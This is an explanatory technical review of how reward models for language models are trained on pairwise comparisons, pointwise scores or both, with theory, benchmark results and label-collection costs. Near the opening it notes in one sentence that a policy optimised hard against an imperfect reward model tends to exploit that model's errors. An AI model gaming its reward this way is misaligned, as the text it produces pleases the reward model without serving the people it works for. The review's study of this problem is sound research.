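# Training reward models on both comparisons and scores: methods, costs and effects

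## Reward models, comparisons and scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a language model's answer is. It is used in place of a human judge in procedures that need far more judgments than people could give. The best known of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first judge a sample of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments. The language model, now called the policy, then writes new answers to many prompts. The reward model assigns a number to each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more likely. OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI also penalised the policy for moving too far from its starting point, because a policy that optimises hard against an imperfect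 reward model tends to exploit that model's errors.

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without further training the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per prompt from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. A randomly chosen answer met the instructions for 66.5% of prompts, compared with 76.5% for the answer that an ordinary reward model ranked highest.

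### Two kinds of label, two losses

A comparison, or pairwise label, records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Some datasets also record how much better it is, and some allow ties. A score, or pointwise label, is an absolute rating of a single response. In HelpSteer, a public dataset from 2023, annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Hybrid supervision means training one reward model on both kinds of label.

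Each kind has its own loss, the quantity that training drives down. For comparisons the standard choice rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, which turns two rewards into the probability that the first response wins:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the response that the rater chose. For scores, the usual choice is a regression loss, which averages (r − s)², the squared difference between the predicted reward r and the label s, over the responses.

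Suppose a rater prefers response A to response B and scores them 2 and 1. Four reward models might return these rewards:

| Rewards for A and B | Bradley-Terry loss | Regression loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 102 and 101 | 0.313 | 10,000 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.313 | 1 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.00005 | 202.5 |

The first two rows have the same Bradley-Terry loss because the gap between the rewards is 1 in both. Comparisons don't fix the absolute level of the rewards, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. The loss does depend on the size of the gap. A gap of 10 amounts to near certainty about the winner, so the loss in the last row is almost zero.

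*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the regression loss for one prompt into the error in the gaps between responses and the squared error in the prompt's average reward. In the second row of the table, the gap is correct but the average is off by 100, so the whole loss of 10,000 comes from the average. In the third row, the average is correct but the order is wrong, so the whole loss of 1 comes from the gap. The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for the error in the average.

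### Scalar reward models and generative judges

The classic reward model is scalar, meaning that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response. It is a language model whose output layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that produces this number. It is fast because it generates no text, but this also means its score comes without an explanation.

A generative judge keeps the ordinary output layer. It writes an evaluation and then states a score or a winner. Jian and colleagues show both formats with a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. When their judge saw the answers one at a time, it wrote out criteria and gave 8.3 to a vinegar soak and 4.8 to scrubbing with a brush. When it saw both together, it wrote out criteria and then gave the letter of the vinegar soak. Generative judges are slower than scalar models, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025)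 conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that they typically beat scalar models built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially best-of-N selection.

Developers can train a judge to imitate written evaluations, and many then train it further with reinforcement learning, using the judge itself as the policy. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several evaluations of each input, called rollouts, and a fixed rule rewards each one, for instance with 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If one rollout in four is right, the average is 0.25, so the right one gets +0.75 after the subtraction and the others get −0.25. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm makes the text of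 above-average rollouts more likely and that of below-average ones less likely, while limiting the size of each update. If every verdict in a group is right, every reward equals the average, so the judge learns nothing from that group.

A judge's reward can depend on much more than whether its verdict is right or wrong. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to score and rank a whole group of answers at once. Agreement with the reference scores and ranking makes up 85% of the reward, and a well-formed output makes up the other 15%. Misordering two answers of very different quality lowers the reward more than misordering two of similar quality.

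The main types differ in what the network reads:

| Type of model | Usual label | What it reads in training | What it reads at use | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | Comparison | Two responses, one at a time | One response | A number |
| Scalar, regression loss | Score | One response | One response | A number |
| Pairwise generative judge | Comparison | Two responses together | Two responses together | An evaluation and a winner |
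| Pointwise generative judge | Score | One response | One response | An evaluation and a score |

### The input gap and the scale gap

Two separate problems can arise between training and use, and it is easy to run them together because both start from comparisons.

The input gap, usually called the training-inference gap or mismatch, affects generative judges trained only to compare two answers side by side, because most reinforcement-learning algorithms need a number for each answer. A developer can still give the judge pairs and convert its verdicts into numbers, such as the share of rival answers that each answer beats, but this takes more judge calls as the number of answers grows. Jian and colleagues argue that the conversion also introduces approximation errors and makes training less stable, though they support the stability claim with earlier work and not with an experiment of their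 own. The alternative is to have the judge score each answer separately, which it was not trained to do.

A scalar Bradley-Terry model learns from the same comparisons but does not have this gap, because it scores one response at a time in both training and use. During training, only the loss compares the chosen response's score with the rejected response's score.

A reward model trained only on comparisons is not calibrated across prompts. Its training doesn't fix the constant it adds to the rewards for each prompt, so a reward of 5 on one prompt and a reward of 5 on another may not mean the same quality. In 2022, a team at OpenAI dealt with part of the problem by shifting all rewards by one constant before reinforcement learning, so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0. This shift sets the general level of the rewards but doesn't correct offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

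The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine a constant that all answers to a prompt share in their scores. For many purposes this is harmless. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant affects neither. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also does not change the best policy under RLHF's usual penalty. The constant matters when a developer uses scores across different prompts, for example by keeping the top 30% of a large pool as training data or accepting every answer above a fixed threshold.

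Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models (1.7 billion parameters) on the same 6,667 pairs of responses with different losses, then had each model pick the top 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 HelpSteer prompts. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, the Bradley-Terry models' picks averaged 3.04 and the regression models' picks averaged 3.22, compared with 2.83 for random picks. But the two kinds of model were about equally good at ordering answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry models' accuracy was 66.8% and the regression models' was 68.1%, a difference within the noise.

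That comparison changes the whole loss, whereas a second experiment removed only the part of the regression loss that concerns the prompt's average. The resulting models ordered answers to the same prompt slightly better than the full regression models (76.1% against 75.3%) but still picked a set rated 0.118 points lower.

It is unclear how much these differences matter for a finished language model. In a preliminary check, the same paper filtered training data once by raw rewards and once by rewards with each prompt's average subtracted. The two filters kept quite different data, but the policies trained on the resulting datasets were indistinguishable.

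Training on scores does not fully close the scale gap either. The paper also tested six released reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. For five of the six, including at least two trained on ratings, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% of those in its successor, HelpSteer2. Some of that shift may reflect a real difference between the answers, because the two datasets draw them from different sources.

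### RewardBench, RM-Bench and their successors

The two most common tests in this literature cannot detect a scale gap because they only compare responses to the same prompt. RewardBench, from 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models. It has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, grouped into ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher reward, so guessing yields 50%.

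RM-Bench, also from 2024, tests whether a reward model judges responses by substance or style. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that it has 1,327 prompts, each with three correct and three incorrect responses that vary in length and formatting. On the hard level, the incorrect response is more polished than the correct one, and some otherwise strong models do badly. In the scores that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects, one 27-billion-parameter reward model gets 88.9% on the easy level and 42.1% on the hard level, which is worse than guessing.

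Both tests are old, and the best models score close to the maximum on them. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls RewardBench nearly saturated, and the best model listed in *Patterning in Practice* averages 96.0% on RM-Bench. Researchers still use both tests. For example, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) evaluates on both.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the direct successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not previously released. For most prompts the model must find the one right answer among four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. One group of prompts, called Ties, has several equally right answers, as with "Name a color of the rainbow". For these prompts, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one,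 and it also earns credit when the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Ties therefore tests the size of rewards as well as their order, though only within one prompt.

Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with best-of-N results, but in RLHF a high-scoring reward model could do poorly if it came from a different model family than the policy. RewardBench 2 also tested each generative judge in two ways, picking the best of four answers and rating answers one at a time, and reported only the better result. A judge's rank therefore does not show whether it can score a single answer.

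Newer papers tend to use several tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* adds PPE Correctness, which has 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions, and JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers that differ in correctness. More specialised tests include *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), in which a model ranks two to four long research reports. Of these tests, only Poolwise, the protocol used in the 30% experiments above, compares answers across prompts.

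### The claim about hybrid methods

Training on both kinds of label seems likely to close both gaps. A judge trained on single responses as well as pairs should be able to handle either, and scores show how good a response is, which comparisons leave open. In their review of earlier work, Jian and colleagues write that such methods "often incur additional computational costs and annotation burdens". They name three generative judges that combine the two signals: RewardAnything, Prometheus 2 and Atla's Selene Mini. The same sentence also covers methods that use an outside model to write grading criteria, so it is unclear how much of the criticism applies to mixing labels.

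They do not measure how long any of these hybrid methods takes or how many labels it needs. Their timing tables cover only Bradley-Terry models and their own judge, which learns to score from comparisons alone.

The claim is plausible, because someone has to produce a second label and a model that trains on two formats has more text to process. But the size of the burden depends on where the second label comes from. Lee and colleagues cite work that built preference pairs from GPT-4's numerical ratings, which required no further annotation. Comparisons derived this way also add no information to the ratings, so it is unclear when a second label is worth having.

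## What comparisons and scores each tell a reward model

Comparisons derived from scores add no information, but several groups that derive them report better reward models. They pair two responses to the same prompt and keep only the order of the two scores or the gap between them. A small example with four scores illustrates one reason why discarding information might help, and what is lost.

### A lenient prompt and a harsh one

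Suppose two kinds of answer, A and B, are each scored on two prompts. A scores 9 and B scores 8 on the first prompt, and they score 4 and 3 on the second. A is better by one point both times, and the five-point drop between prompts may only mean that a harsher rater scored the second.

Now suppose that three quarters of the A answers in the dataset belong to the harsh prompt and three quarters of the B answers to the lenient one. A's average score is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 5.25, and B's is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.75. A regression model that cannot distinguish the two prompts will learn to score B higher, which is wrong under both prompts. More data with the same imbalance won't correct this. A model that learns from score differences within each prompt will favor A, because A scores 1 point higher than B under both.

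But the raters may have been equally strict, and both answers to the second prompt may simply have been bad. In that case 4 and 3 were accurate scores, and subtracting them loses useful information. Both differences are 1, so they don't show that one prompt received two good answers and the other two poor ones. A developer who wants to keep every answer above 7 needs to know that. The four scores fit both explanations equally well, so the choice between scores and differences depends on what the developer knows about the raters and on what the rewards are for. Liu and colleagues give similar advice about use in their survey, recommending independent scores where each candidate needs a specific value and comparisons where only relative quality matters.

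### Two losses on the same scores

Lee and colleagues turn this example into a general theory. Their dataset has N_x prompts with N_a scored responses to each, so N = N_x × N_a scores in all. They compare two learners. One uses the ordinary regression loss, which they call value regression. The other uses value-difference regression, which penalises the squared error in the predicted gap between each pair of responses to the same prompt. In the example, it would fit the two gaps of 1. This method uses the size of each gap, which is missing from data that record only which response won.

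Value-difference regression can be computed from the errors on individual responses, without going through every pair (100 responses make 4,950 pairs). The squared errors over all pairs add up to a multiple of the summed squared deviations of each response's error from the prompt's average error. Up to a constant factor, the loss is therefore the regression loss without its term for the prompt's average error, which is the same change that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested.

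The central assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

r*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x)

Here x is the prompt and a is the response. The model can learn the first part, f*. The second part, b*, is a nuisance term that depends only on the prompt, such as leniency, and the model may be unable to represent it. Lee and colleagues judge each method by its regret, the average true reward lost by picking the response the model ranks first instead of the best one. Since b* is the same for every response to a prompt, it has no effect on regret. The results that follow all depend on this measure, which does not penalize value-difference regression for discarding information about whether any answer was good.

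### The bounds for a finite list of candidates

The simplest version of the theory has the learner choose from a finite list of M candidate reward functions. Lee and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the chosen function after subtracting each prompt's average, and a small error of this kind implies small regret as long as the data cover the relevant responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than:

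Value regression: 2ε + [(22F² + 4FR)/N_x + 18σ²/N] × log(M/δ)

Value-difference regression: (8/3) × [7F²/N_x + (12σ² + 8FR)/N] × log(2M/δ)

| Term | Meaning | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2ε | ε is the mean squared error of the best candidate, including any prompt offset it cannot represent | Only a better list of candidates |
| F²/N_x | F is the largest reward, in absolute value, that any candidate gives | More prompts |
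| FR/N_x or FR/N | R is the largest possible score, so it includes the nuisance | More prompts for value regression, more prompts or more responses for value-difference regression |
| σ²/N | σ² is the variance of the noise in the scores | More prompts or more responses |
| log(M/δ) | The price of a longer list and of greater certainty | A shorter list or a larger δ |

The printed theorem divides 2ε by N_x, but the proof and the paper's summary table do not. The undivided form must be correct, because Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression's regret stays constant regardless of the number of prompts. That would be impossible if the term shrank as N_x grew.

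Like the example above, the constructed case has two prompts, two responses, uneven sampling and a leniency gap larger than the quality gap. Value regression picks the worse response under both prompts and loses one eighth of the maximum score. By their formula, the chance of this is above 99.9% once the dataset has 100 sampled prompts. Value-difference regression almost certainly picks the better response on the same data if each prompt has at least two responses.

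It is less clear how often this failure affects real reward models. It requires an offset that varies between prompts, a link between prompts and kinds of response, and a model that cannot represent the offset. A reward model built on a language model reads the prompt, so it can learn that answers to hard maths questions tend to score low. But it cannot learn from the text that a prompt happened to go to a strict rater. Taking the difference between two responses' scores also leaves some biases in place. If a rater marks down long answers, responses of different lengths receive different penalties, which do not cancel. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their assumption holds for language models.

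The second advantage of differencing is smaller. The FR term falls as the total number of scores grows, rather than the number of prompts, which helps when leniency makes R much larger than F. With the printed constants, though, value-difference regression has a lower FR term only with six or more responses per prompt, and its noise term is always higher (32σ²/N against 18σ²/N). These are upper bounds with loose constants, so they don't show which method is better for a dataset with two or four responses per prompt.

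### Why neither loss always wins

The finite case makes differencing look nearly free. The picture changes for linear models, where the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response. Value regression still pays for misspecification, through ε and through three further terms that measure how the misfit lines up with the features. If there is no misfit, all of these vanish and the two bounds become, apart from constants and logarithms:

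Value regression: σ²d/N + R²α₀²d/N²

Value-difference regression: σ²d_C/N + R²α_C²d_C/N²

The number d_C counts the directions in which responses to the same prompt differ, so it is at most d. The quantity α₀ measures how far the most extreme single response stands out from a typical one, and α_C measures the same for pairs. A large value of either means that a few rare points carry much of the information.

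Lee and colleagues give two small cases in which these quantities diverge. The first has one prompt and one feature, and the reward is an unknown weight times the feature. The feature equals 2 for a small share of responses, say 1%, and 1 for the rest. Any single score gives information about the weight, but a comparison does so only if the two responses have different feature values, as they do in about 2% of random pairs. In this case, α₀ is about 2 and α_C is about 7.1.

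In the second case, a prompt feature is on for 1% of prompts, and another feature splits the responses to every prompt evenly. α₀ is about 7.1 and α_C is about 1.4. The rare prompt feature makes value regression harder, but it cancels out of the difference between any two responses to the same prompt.

These quantities appear in terms that shrink as 1/N², so they matter mostly in small datasets. A sharper analysis in the paper's appendix shows that, when the model is correctly specified, the leading noise term is also no larger for value regression than for differencing. Differencing therefore has no general advantage when there is no nuisance to remove.

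### The experiments

A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt shows both effects. The true value depends on one property of the response, and responses to the same prompt mostly share the same value of that property. The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of value-difference regression, so a positive number means value-difference regression did better. The true values have a mean square of 1.

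| Share of responses with the opposite property | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.0019 | +0.0090 | +0.0340 | +0.1250 |

When some prompts show both kinds of response, value regression does slightly better than differencing if there is no offset, but differencing does better by a much larger margin once the offset is large. In the top row, no prompt shows both kinds, so differences contain no information about the contrast that matters, and value regression does much better at every offset tested.

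The responses in this simulation always varied a good deal in other properties, so the variation has to be in what makes an answer good. A dataset whose pairs differ in length and tone but seldom in correctness would probably have the same weakness.

For a test on language-model data, the same team took 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets, generated 1,000 responses to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and scored the responses with three existing reward models. The team then trained linear scorers on the language model's internal representations of the responses to 800 of the prompts, and used them to pick the best of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200. With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, value-difference regression had significantly lower regret under all three reward models. At 512 responses, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

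Few human datasets have close to 64 ratings per prompt, so this result applies mainly to automatic scores, which are easy to produce in large numbers. The source of the labels may also have favoured differencing. Two of the three reward models belong to the Skywork family, which was trained on preferences. A model trained that way can add an arbitrary offset to all its scores for a prompt, and differencing removes that offset.

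The third experiment is too small to provide more than weak evidence. It used scorers trained on estimated chances of success to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition maths problems. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 problems with pairwise training and 15 without it. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10. Each result comes from a single search run. The pairwise loss was Bradley-Terry on wins and losses, which the theory does not cover.

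### A mixed record elsewhere

Earlier studies disagree, as one would expect from the theory. Several concern process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. The raw label for a step is often a Q-value, an estimate of how likely the solution is to succeed from that step. A search program obtains this estimate by completing the solution many times. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model to guide small language models through such a search. It converted Q-values into pairs of good and bad steps, and Lee and colleagues report that this gave better mathematical accuracy than regression on the Q-values themselves.

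*From Scores to Preferences* (2025) does something similar for recorded speech. One of its training methods rewards a judge only for ordering two samples correctly. Lee and colleagues cite the paper as another case of pairwise training outperforming score regression, but the comparison measured ordering accuracy, which the pairwise loss trains.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), however, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. In their Atari ablations, neither preferences nor regression on numerical returns gave consistently better play. Lee and colleagues also cite ranking experiments from 2013 in which the winner changed with the choice of kernel, the function that measures similarity between data points. None of these studies measured prompt offsets or feature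 geometry, so they are compatible with the theory but don't test it.

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one released process reward model twice on the same correct and incorrect steps. One run used a pointwise loss that labels each step as right or wrong, and the other used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of steps with the same preceding work. The original model accepted 69.34% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, a test of step-level judgment. Pointwise training reduced this to 67.26%, and pairwise training reduced it to 61.75%.

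Their explanation uses an example in which a correct step scores 0.85 and a wrong but plausible one scores 0.80, so the order is already right. The pointwise loss still treats 0.80 as a large error and pushes it towards 0, which can also lower the correct step's score because the two steps share most of their reasoning. The pairwise loss only widens the gap between the two scores.

False positives are difficult to use as evidence here because counting them requires a threshold, and the pairwise loss, as Agrawal and colleagues show, does not depend on the overall level of the two scores. A model that scored everything lower would accept fewer wrong steps but also miss more correct ones. Part of the improvement looks like this kind of shift. In a closely related pairwise run, false positives fell to 61.13% while missed correct steps rose from 4.27% to 7.10%. This fits poorly with the paper's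 theorem, which assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps. But PRMBench's overall score rose from 65.5 to 67.0, so a shift in level can't explain the whole effect.

False positives limit the accuracy best-of-N can reach. If a share p of answers is right, and the reward model accepts all of those plus a share α of the wrong ones, the chance of picking a right answer approaches p/(p + (1 − p)α) as N grows. With p at 50%, lowering α from 67.26% to 61.75% would raise this limit from 59.8% to 61.8%. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies error rates for steps to whole answers. The full PRISM method reaches a false-positive rate of 47.13%, but it also uses many more training pairs, with harder wrong steps, and an easy-to-hard training order.

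### Whether comparisons need the Bradley-Terry model

Lee and colleagues turn scores into pairs, whereas Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, turn comparisons into labels for single responses. They prove that, with enough comparisons and under smoothness assumptions, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. They then argue that this is more than is needed to choose the best response, which only requires putting responses in the right order. Any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves that order.

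Their alternative is an ordinary classifier trained on single responses, each labeled "won" or "lost". The reward is the classifier's confidence that the response won. The labels are crude. In the leniency example, the answer that scored 8 points is labeled "lost" and the one that scored 4 is labeled "won".

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, which covered six base models and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. Existing reward models chose between responses in place of human raters, and the researchers added errors to those choices. When the trained models picked the best of 500 responses, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models and lost less as the labels got noisier. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their advantage therefore depends on clean labels,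 and a disappointing Bradley-Terry model is not by itself evidence that the developer needs scores.

The same paper questions the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Two responses that one model writes to one prompt are often about equally good, so the rater's choice is close to random. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so under the paper's assumptions the labels are more often right. In the experiments, training on these cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models. The comparisons helped most when the responses to each prompt were alike, and had no clear downside when the responses were diverse.

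Cross-prompt comparisons also matter for the scale gap. Comparing the 8-point answer with the 4-point answer provides information that is lost when taking differences within prompts. With enough such pairs, a Bradley-Terry model can no longer shift each prompt's rewards by an arbitrary constant. If the pairs are derived from existing scores, however, they also carry over the leniency in those scores. A single person comparing the two answers directly would at least apply one standard to both, but simulated raters cannot show whether people can do this reliably for, say, a poem and a bug fix.

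### What this implies for mixing

Lee and colleagues compare two losses on the same scores. They test a mixture of the two in one simulation but do not prove that a mixture is best. They trained on a weighted sum of the losses and chose the weight that best predicted differences on held-out prompts. The result came close to the better of the two pure losses wherever both kinds of response appeared. The mixture is therefore useful mainly because it helps a developer who doesn't know how large the offsets are avoid picking the wrong loss. The method failed when the relevant contrast never appeared within a prompt, because the differences used to choose the weight then held no information about that contrast.

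*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) gives more direct evidence that the two losses complement each other. Its model guides a tree search in which each branch is a different partial solution. Performance fell when training left out the pairwise term, which teaches the model to rank alternatives that share the same earlier steps. The paper also calls the squared-error term crucial, because the search must choose between steps on different branches, and a model trained only on local preferences may lose the ability to rank those. This resembles the leniency problem, because raising every score within a branch by the same amount doesn't change the ranking there but can change how its steps rank against those on other branches.

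A pairwise loss can also keep some of the information that scores add. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) reports that a standard ranking loss did worse because it did not sufficiently distinguish small differences in value between steps from large ones, and adds a margin to emphasise the large differences. A developer who has scores can therefore keep the size of the differences without using a second label or fitting absolute levels.

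All of these methods rearrange existing labels, but a comparison that a person makes separately can contain information that the scores lack. For example, a rater who gives two answers 3 out of 4 may still prefer one, and no loss can recover that preference from the two scores. Lee and colleagues' bounds do not cover this case. The work on SMORM, a scalar reward model that learns from both kinds of label, includes its own theorems about combining them. Datasets in which people both rated and compared the same responses let researchers check how much the second judgment adds.

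## Collecting both kinds of label and what it costs

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which the same people scored and compared the same responses. It builds on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts from real users and two responses to each. The NVIDIA team hired annotators through the data company Scale AI and collected the comparisons alongside the scores. They released only the scores at first, because they lacked the resources to test whether the comparisons were useful, and released the comparisons in October 2024.

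### How the annotators worked

Each annotator read a prompt and two responses, then rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then compared the two responses by choosing one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), and wrote a justification. Wang and colleagues left zero off the scale, which ruled out ties, because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", was only for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

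The guidelines ranked following the instructions first, then factual correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to use "slightly better" for pairs that did not differ on the first two criteria. If two responses seemed equal in every other way, they were to prefer the shorter one. Some slight preferences may therefore reflect the length rule more than a judgment of quality.

Scale AI gave each task to three to five annotators. For each task, the team kept the three preferences closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the task if those three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of tasks. For example, they would drop a task with preferences of −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, which made up 22% of the remaining pairs. Together,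 the two filters removed about 30% of the comparisons that NVIDIA paid for, leaving 7,118 pairs in the final dataset.

Agreement between annotators rose at each filtering step. Wang and colleagues measured it with a form of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after the team kept the three closest labels for each task and dropped tasks whose labels were scattered, and 0.878 after they dropped the near-ties. For the helpfulness ratings it was 0.791.

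Keeping only the closest three of five labels raises agreement, so these figures don't show that people compare more reliably than they score. Dropping near-ties raises kappa further for comparisons, and ratings have no equivalent step, so 0.843 is a fairer figure to compare with 0.791.

### What the comparisons added

The preferences correlated strongly with the difference between the two helpfulness scores (r = 0.90), so the comparisons mostly repeated what the scores already showed. They added the most information where the scores were equal. Response 2 had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs, Response 1 had the higher score in 33.9%, and the scores were equal in 26.8%. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the equal-score pairs, or 12% of all pairs. In another 7.4% of pairs, the scores differed but the averaged preference was zero, which gives a reason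 to doubt the order the scores implied.

Part of that 12% might have been available without a comparison. If the team rounded the average helpfulness scores as they rounded the preferences, responses averaging 2.7 and 3.3 would both count as 3, even though the unrounded scores would already show which was rated higher.

Small preferences are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 pairs of responses twice. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers left the pairs with slight preferences out of their tests. Averaging three annotators' judgments, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

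The correlation of 0.90 may overstate how closely scores predict an independent comparison. Someone who has just given two responses a 3 and a 2 is unlikely to then prefer the one they gave a 2. The comparison could also have influenced the scores, because the annotator had both responses at hand while scoring.

For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of 13 crowd workers score responses and another group of 13 compare them. The two kinds of label matched on 40.6% of 500 pairs. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the two formats produced opposite winners.

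It is unclear how much of this mismatch comes from the format. The two formats agreed 63.1% of the time, counting a tie in only one format as half a match. By the same measure, a single worker agreed with the majority of three others on 62.7% of comparisons when the format stayed the same. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because each label in the format test pooled three people and should have been less noisy. But ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the mismatch. Collecting both labels from one person in one sitting, as NVIDIA did, should produce fewer contradictions, but the second label is then a less independent opinion.

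### The cost of one task

For each HelpSteer2-Preference task, an annotator gives ten ratings, one preference and about 100 words of justification. Three annotators therefore produce 30 ratings, three preferences and about 300 words. Wang and colleagues report neither times nor pay, so the following example uses assumed values: four minutes to read and check both responses, 10 seconds per rating, 20 seconds for the preference, four minutes for the justification, and a wage of $18 an hour, the rate Bansal and colleagues paid their crowd workers.

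| Labels collected | Time per annotator | Cost with three annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 260 s | $3.90 |
| Ten ratings only | 340 s | $5.10 |
| Ten ratings and a preference, same person | 360 s | $5.40 |
| Ten ratings, a preference and a justification, same person | 600 s | $9.00 |
| Ten ratings from one person, a preference from another | 340 s + 260 s | $9.00 (six people) |

Adding a preference costs $0.30 when the annotators have already read both responses and $3.90 when new annotators have to read them. If filtering then removes 30% of the comparisons, the $0.30 becomes $0.43 per pair kept. The saving is smaller for short texts. If reading took 40 seconds instead of four minutes, a separate comparison would cost three times as much as an added one, instead of 13 times. A project that already collects comparisons could likewise add one helpfulness score per response for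 another $0.30.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. Annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, or 9% more. The paper attributes the small difference to the careful reading that even a plain choice required.

Justifications take much longer to collect. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to judge an item and then about five minutes to explain their reasoning aloud. Writing 100 words may take more or less time than explaining aloud, but it will probably take far longer than choosing an option. Wang and colleagues' best reward model didn't use the justifications, so a developer who only wants a scalar reward model could leave them out.

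Asking annotators how strong their preference is seems to add little time. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45.2 seconds for a plain choice and 52.8 seconds for a five-point scale. Each format had only five annotators, though, so differences between them could explain the gap.

### Whether comparing is faster than scoring

In the example, a preference takes somewhat longer than a rating once the reading is done, though many researchers assume that comparing is faster. In an early test, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 crowd workers. Each worker either gave a number for every item or picked the item with the higher number from each pair. To measure errors on the same basis, the team turned the numbers into comparisons between consecutive items.

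| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Judging areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photos | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
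| Identifying pitches | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every case, but the times are for the whole task, and workers give fewer answers when they see items in pairs. If each of the ten taglines appeared in one pair, five comparisons took 251 seconds, or about 50 seconds each, and ten scores took 342 seconds, or about 34 seconds each. Comparing would then have taken less time per tagline but more per label.

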